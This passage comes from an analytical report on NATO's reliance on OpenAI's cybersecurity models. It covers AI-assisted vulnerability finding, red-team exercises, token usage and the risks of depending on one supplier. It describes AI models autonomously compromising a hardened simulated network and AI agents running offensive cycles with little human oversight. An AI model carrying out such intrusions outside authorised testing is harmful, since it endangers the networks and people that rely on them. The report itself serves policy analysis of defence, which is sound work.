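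The figure can't be used to rate OpenAI's models either, because it combines results from several companies' models. A model that contributed only eight of the 88 issues could have been wrong about half of them while the combined rate stayed at 95 per cent. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions. All four now have fixes, but the result doesn't include an error rate.

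### CERT Polska's six vulnerabilities

CERT Polska's work on MikroTik's network equipment is a good example of AI helping experts with a real product. The six vulnerabilities were in RouterOS, the equipment's operating system. Zorz also reported that the Polish researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems.

The check on real equipment is stronger evidence than a model's analysis of code alone. A flaw that looks serious in the code may be harmless in practice, perhaps because another part of the system blocks the dangerous input. CERT Polska established that these flaws mattered, and MikroTik fixed them.

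How much the models contributed is harder to judge. Skilled researchers chose where to look and which leads to follow, and they might have found some of the six without AI. There are no public figures for how long the work took or how many leads came to nothing. Having a second team of similar skill search the same software without AI would have made the comparison much clearer, but it would have tied up scarce specialists when there were real flaws to fix.

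### Why a live operation is different

Software doesn't react when someone looks for flaws in it. Researchers with their own copy of a router's operating system can test an idea, get it wrong and try again the next day. If they are right once in 50 attempts, they have lost only time on the other 49 and have still found a vulnerability.

A high confirmation rate in a code review doesn't measure how well an agent can handle an operation against an opponent. The opponent may notice a failed attempt and can then disconnect the system, install a fix or leave false information for the intruder to find. The flaw may not exist on the opponent's equipment. Even if the agent gets in, the commander may have needed the effect two hours earlier, when the soldiers were outside the building.

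Tests on simulated networks come closer to the exercise. In December, Zeljka Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models had autonomously compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the test. The network's builders had made it difficult to attack and had not planted a route for the models to discover.

This is much better evidence than a code review that a model can carry out a long series of offensive steps. Sarjakivi and Moilanen concluded from plans written by 2025 models that agents were not ready to carry out defensive operations autonomously, and that conclusion now looks dated. Defence is a different job, but the newer models can clearly do more than write plans. It is less clear how they would fare against skilled people actively defending the network, because it is not established that anyone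 was defending Zero Energy.

FDD (2026), an American think tank, described another exercise, this one with a live opponent. NATO teams defended critical infrastructure against Ukrainian specialists, who played attackers from the fictional country of Karti. The attackers caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure, and spread AI-generated social media messages to undermine trust in the government. The NATO teams won narrowly, successfully defending the infrastructure in two of three scenarios.

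Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who directs the German armed forces' Centre for Digitalization, thought the Ukrainians had stronger AI skills, worked faster and solved problems more creatively. The Ukrainians still lost, but three scenarios are too few to show that AI skills were unimportant. The two teams also differed in many ways, and the Ukrainians' wartime experience could explain their speed as well as AI could.

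At Crossed Swords, a monitoring group like the yellow team of earlier editions could count how often it detected red teams with and without agents. The organisers could record which objectives each team achieved and how long its members spent supervising any agents. With enough teams and comparable missions, they could find out whether agents help attackers reach their objectives or mainly make the attackers easier to detect.

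## Does NATO's wider use of OpenAI's models make it dependent on one supplier?

NATO uses OpenAI's models heavily, but there is no public evidence that it would struggle without them. Heavy use becomes dependence when replacing a supplier would take too long or would leave networks badly protected in the meantime. For example, a hospital that uses an AI agent to sort its security alerts could go back to human analysts for a week if it still employed enough of them. If it had let most of them go, it would fall behind on alerts by the second night. There is no public information on how easily NATO could make a similar switch.

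### What the NCIA has arranged

In its post about Crossed Swords, OpenAI also announced that it gives NATO's "core institutions" access to its advanced cybersecurity models through the NCIA, the agency that runs and protects NATO's own networks. Zorz reported that the access comes through Daybreak. "Core institutions" probably means NATO's headquarters, commands and agencies rather than the armed forces of its 32 members. National agencies in France, Germany and Poland have their own access to OpenAI's models.

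No start date appears to be public. In March 2026, Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* reported that OpenAI was considering a deal to supply AI for the alliance's unclassified networks, and that the talks could still end without one. Daybreak opened in May, and OpenAI had monthly usage figures by 17 November, so the work had probably begun by October. The March talks may have led to the NCIA arrangement, or the two may be separate.

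The same talks are the best available clue to whether NATO would use OpenAI's models on its classified networks. At first the plan seemed to cover all of NATO's systems, but an OpenAI spokesperson said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had misspoken and that the plan covered only unclassified ones. No report shows that the November announcement settled the point. Some of the work would not need access to classified networks, because the NCIA could review a copy of a program's source code on a separate computer.

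The terms of NATO's access are also undisclosed. It could have a paid contract, a trial or free access. OpenAI has disclosed more about its work for the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out limits on surveillance and provides for "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers" to help the government. Similar terms for NATO would show how much notice OpenAI must give before it changes or withdraws the service. That notice matters more for dependence than how much NATO uses the service.

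### What 300 billion tokens a month means

OpenAI reported that NATO had used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month", or about 225 billion words at three quarters of an English word per token.

"Up to" means the figure is a peak, so other months may have been close to it or far below it. EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers. The figure is for NATO's network defence, not for the agents in Tallinn.

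The number is so large partly because agents reread the same text at every step. A language model does not normally retain text from the previous step of a task, so the program that runs the agent sends the earlier text again each time. Suppose the hospital's agent starts work on an alert with 10,000 tokens of instructions and background, and each step adds another 1,000, such as an entry from the maintenance calendar. Over 20 steps, the model reads 10,000 tokens, then 11,000, and so on up to 29,000. In total it reads 390,000 tokens, although the final text is only 29,000 tokens long.

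The number of tokens an agent reads grows faster than the number of steps it takes. If the agent needed 40 steps, it would read 1.18 million tokens, about three times as many as for 20 steps. OpenAI probably specified "raw" tokens because of this repeated reading, since the word suggests a count of everything the models read and wrote, including repeats. Suppliers often charge less for repeated text, so the raw count may be a poor guide to cost.

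At 390,000 tokens per alert, 300 billion tokens a month would cover about 770,000 alerts. A hospital with 400 alerts a night has 12,000 a month, so that would be enough for 64 such hospitals. NATO's actual tasks are undisclosed and may be nothing like this, but the comparison shows that a large organisation could use 300 billion tokens a month on fairly ordinary work.

The figure measures use, not benefit. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search uses more tokens than one that finds the answer immediately. To judge the benefit, the NCIA would have to count results, such as the vulnerabilities it repaired or the intrusions it caught sooner.

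### What the NCIA wants to learn

Dylan Browne, the NCIA's general manager, said in a statement that Zorz quoted that as adoption grows, the agency will learn more about token consumption, usage patterns and the economics of AI models. He expects this to help it control costs, "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions".

This is some evidence against dependence, because an agency that expects to compare products has not committed itself permanently to one. It also suggests that the larger purchases are still to come. But the NCIA can't learn whether a rival would be better from data on OpenAI's models alone. It would have to give both products the same work and compare the results.

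Token counts could mislead NATO when it compares models. Suppose one model uses 300,000 tokens for each genuine vulnerability it finds, and another uses 900,000 but costs a quarter as much per token. The second is 25 per cent cheaper per vulnerability, despite using three times as many tokens. It would still be a bad choice if it missed the most dangerous flaws.

Comparing models also gets harder the longer an organisation waits. Its staff write instructions that suit one model, connect their tools to it and learn which mistakes to look for. A rival then has to be good enough to justify redoing much of that work. The NCIA could avoid some of this by trying several companies' models early, as ENISA and CERT-EU did in their review.

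### The argument from Carnegie Europe

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), published by the think tank Carnegie Europe four months before OpenAI's announcement, argues that the European Union needs AI for its own defence but relies on American companies for the most advanced models. Washington can restrict access to those models. The need arises because agents can increasingly search for a target's weaknesses and carry out an attack in repeated cycles, with little human help. According to the paper, existing defences will cope badly with software that works continuously and in large numbers, because they assume identifiable human attackers who work through one stage after another.

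The paper recommends that the EU develop a strategy for monitoring in real time, invest in AI defences, and reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models (the most capable ones). The last two conflict in the short run, because the quickest way to get strong AI defences is to buy them from an American company.

Some of the evidence is about the threat. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, and a badly configured database exposed the agents' private messages. This shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible for an agent, but it has little to do with suppliers. Csernatoni and Pawlak also cite a British institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It solved 73 per cent of expert-level security challenges and completed a simulated 32-step intrusion, but struggled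 against a hardened network with active defenders. That limit already looks less reassuring, because two OpenAI models broke into a hardened range in a later test by the same institute.

The evidence on access matters more to the question of dependence. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain critical software. In June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. An American export-control directive then required the company to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer. This was the position in early July, and the rules may have changed since.

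*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the same period from the allies' side. The US government had swung between export controls and wider access, and only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate Mythos at first. European governments wanted access while also building their own defence AI. NATO leaders were about to meet in Ankara, but the official programme was expected to barely address the issue.

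The case is weaker for NATO than for the EU in one respect, because the United States belongs to NATO and would weaken networks its own forces rely on if it cut off the NCIA. But American membership would give NATO little protection from a directive like the one Csernatoni and Pawlak describe. If the US government applied the same rule to OpenAI's models, everyone at the NCIA without American citizenship would lose access, and OpenAI might have to switch off the service for everyone, as Anthropic in effect did.

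### Terms, prices and politics

A supplier can also cause trouble without a government order. OpenAI added new access levels to Daybreak in August and rewrote its description of permitted work in late November. Neither change is known to have harmed NATO, but a customer that relies on the service daily has to adapt each time, perhaps at a bad time.

Prices are another risk, especially for organisations that start on a discount. In September, OpenAI announced subsidised access to Daybreak for defenders of essential services. According to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026), the company wanted them to use the support within six months. A water company that built its security work around the subsidy could face a much larger bill in the spring. There is no evidence that NATO's access is subsidised, but NATO could face the same problem if its current price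 is introductory.

Politics can end an arrangement even when both sides still want the technology. GDN Online reported in March that President Trump had directed the US government to stop working with Anthropic after a dispute over the company's Pentagon contract. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. OpenAI then announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified network, but it could face a similar dispute. An order to American agencies would not bind NATO, but the alliance would be in an awkward position if its largest member had just banned its supplier.

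NATO is aware of the general problem. At its Cyber Defence Conference on 18 November, NATO and industry leaders discussed how to keep digital services fully operational when the alliance needs them most. The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reported NATO's view that it increasingly relies on civilian and commercial systems, which the military does not control, to communicate, transport troops and keep operations going. This reliance long predates language models and includes systems that are harder to replace, such as telephone networks.

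### Other suppliers and a larger budget

One argument against dependence is that NATO already works with several companies. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз з боку росії* (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET as companies NATO is expanding its cooperation with. The Ukrainian site took its report from the news agency UNN, which had cited the Turkish outlet Harici, so the list is third-hand. It also doesn't show what each company supplies. If one protects laptops and another reviews source code, neither can quickly replace the other.

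Several suppliers may also depend on the same model. In August, OpenAI announced that it was putting its cybersecurity models into other security companies' products and services. If NATO bought one of those products as a backup to OpenAI's models, both could fail on the same day. Microsoft is also an investor in OpenAI. Three of the four companies are American, so a change in US policy could affect them together. The fourth, ESET, is based in Slovakia.

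The reported tenfold rise in NATO's cyberdefense spending gives the alliance more room to diversify its suppliers. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*, attribute the figure to an official. InternetUA adds that annual spending went from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which could mean a rise from $20 million to $200 million or from $90 million to $900 million. Its summary of a Financial Times story about Cyber Coalition repeats the supplier list and the tenfold rise, but as background that it does not credit to the newspaper. The tenfold figure is therefore best treated as a NATO official's claim rather than the Financial Times's reporting.

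OpenAI's share of this money is unknown. At a hypothetical average price of $2 per million tokens, a month at the peak of 300 billion tokens would cost $600,000. At $10 per million, it would cost $3 million, or $36 million for a full year at the peak rate. The bill could therefore be a small part of the budget, but NATO could still find the service hard to replace.

More of the money could go to European companies. Browne invited suppliers from all 32 member states to offer secure technology that works across the alliance, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026). He expects the NCIA to create €2.7 billion in business opportunities over two years. That sum covers cloud services, command systems and space as well as AI, and American companies can also compete for it.

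### The cost of a weaker model

Downloadable models give the most direct protection. Once a copy is running on the NCIA's own computers, nobody can withdraw it or raise its price, although the agency would have to pay for the hardware and staff. The organisers of Crossed Swords did this on a small scale in 2025. However, the agency would have to test and install each new version itself.

The strongest objection to all these alternatives is that the replacement may be worse at finding flaws. According to InternetUA, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, warned that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack could shrink from years to hours or even minutes. OpenAI makes a similar case for giving defenders its best models. The company stands to benefit, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.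 If an attacker's model finds a flaw in NATO's email system that the defenders' model misses, the attacker can exploit it even if the defenders' model is European.

The gap matters more for some tasks than others. A modest model may be good enough to check whether a scheduled update explains an alert, but searching for unknown flaws in important software probably justifies the best model available. The NCIA could use OpenAI's models for that search and keep a local model ready for the daily work that can't stop. If OpenAI's service disappeared, the NCIA would lose some ability but could still watch its networks.

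Such a backup is only useful if staff have practised with it. At the November conference, Ellermann-Kingombe called for realistic continuity exercises and spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI-enabled capabilities. The NCIA could switch off OpenAI's models without warning halfway through an exercise and measure how much longer its teams took to find an intruder.
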